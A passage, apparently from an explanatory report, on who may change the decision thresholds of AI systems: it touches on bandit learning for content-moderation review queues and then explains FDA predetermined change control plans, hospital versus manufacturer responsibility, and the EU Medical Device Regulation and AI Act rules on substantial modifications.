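*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) offers some independent support from a later test on labelled posts. Bandit learning generally reduced views of violating posts when reviewers could check between 1% and 15% of them, though it did not help one of the queueing rules. But bandit learning can do little about coded language that none of the risk models recognises.

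### Who may change a medical device's threshold

Meta can recalibrate its scores every five minutes, but the maker of a regulated medical device may need permission to change a single threshold. In the United States, the manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for that permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make to an AI device and how it will assess them. The FDA's recommendations for these plans are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

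Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Other changes may still require a new application. A company that expects hospitals to buy new scanners could propose a procedure for resetting its threshold, including the number of local cases needed and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. Following it would be much faster than applying again after every upgrade, but the company would have to foresee the kind of change.

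The guidance is not legally binding, and the agency's permission goes to the manufacturer, not the hospital. A hospital can change an adjustable threshold within the limits the manufacturer allows. If the threshold isn't adjustable, the hospital has to ask the manufacturer to change it, so it should find out before buying the device how long a reset would take.

European Union law also places most of the responsibility on the manufacturer. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations. A hospital that overrode a fixed threshold could therefore become responsible for showing that the altered device was safe. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a provision similar to the American plans. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment,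 but if the system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Regulators are still developing the rules. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include more guidance on AI, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.
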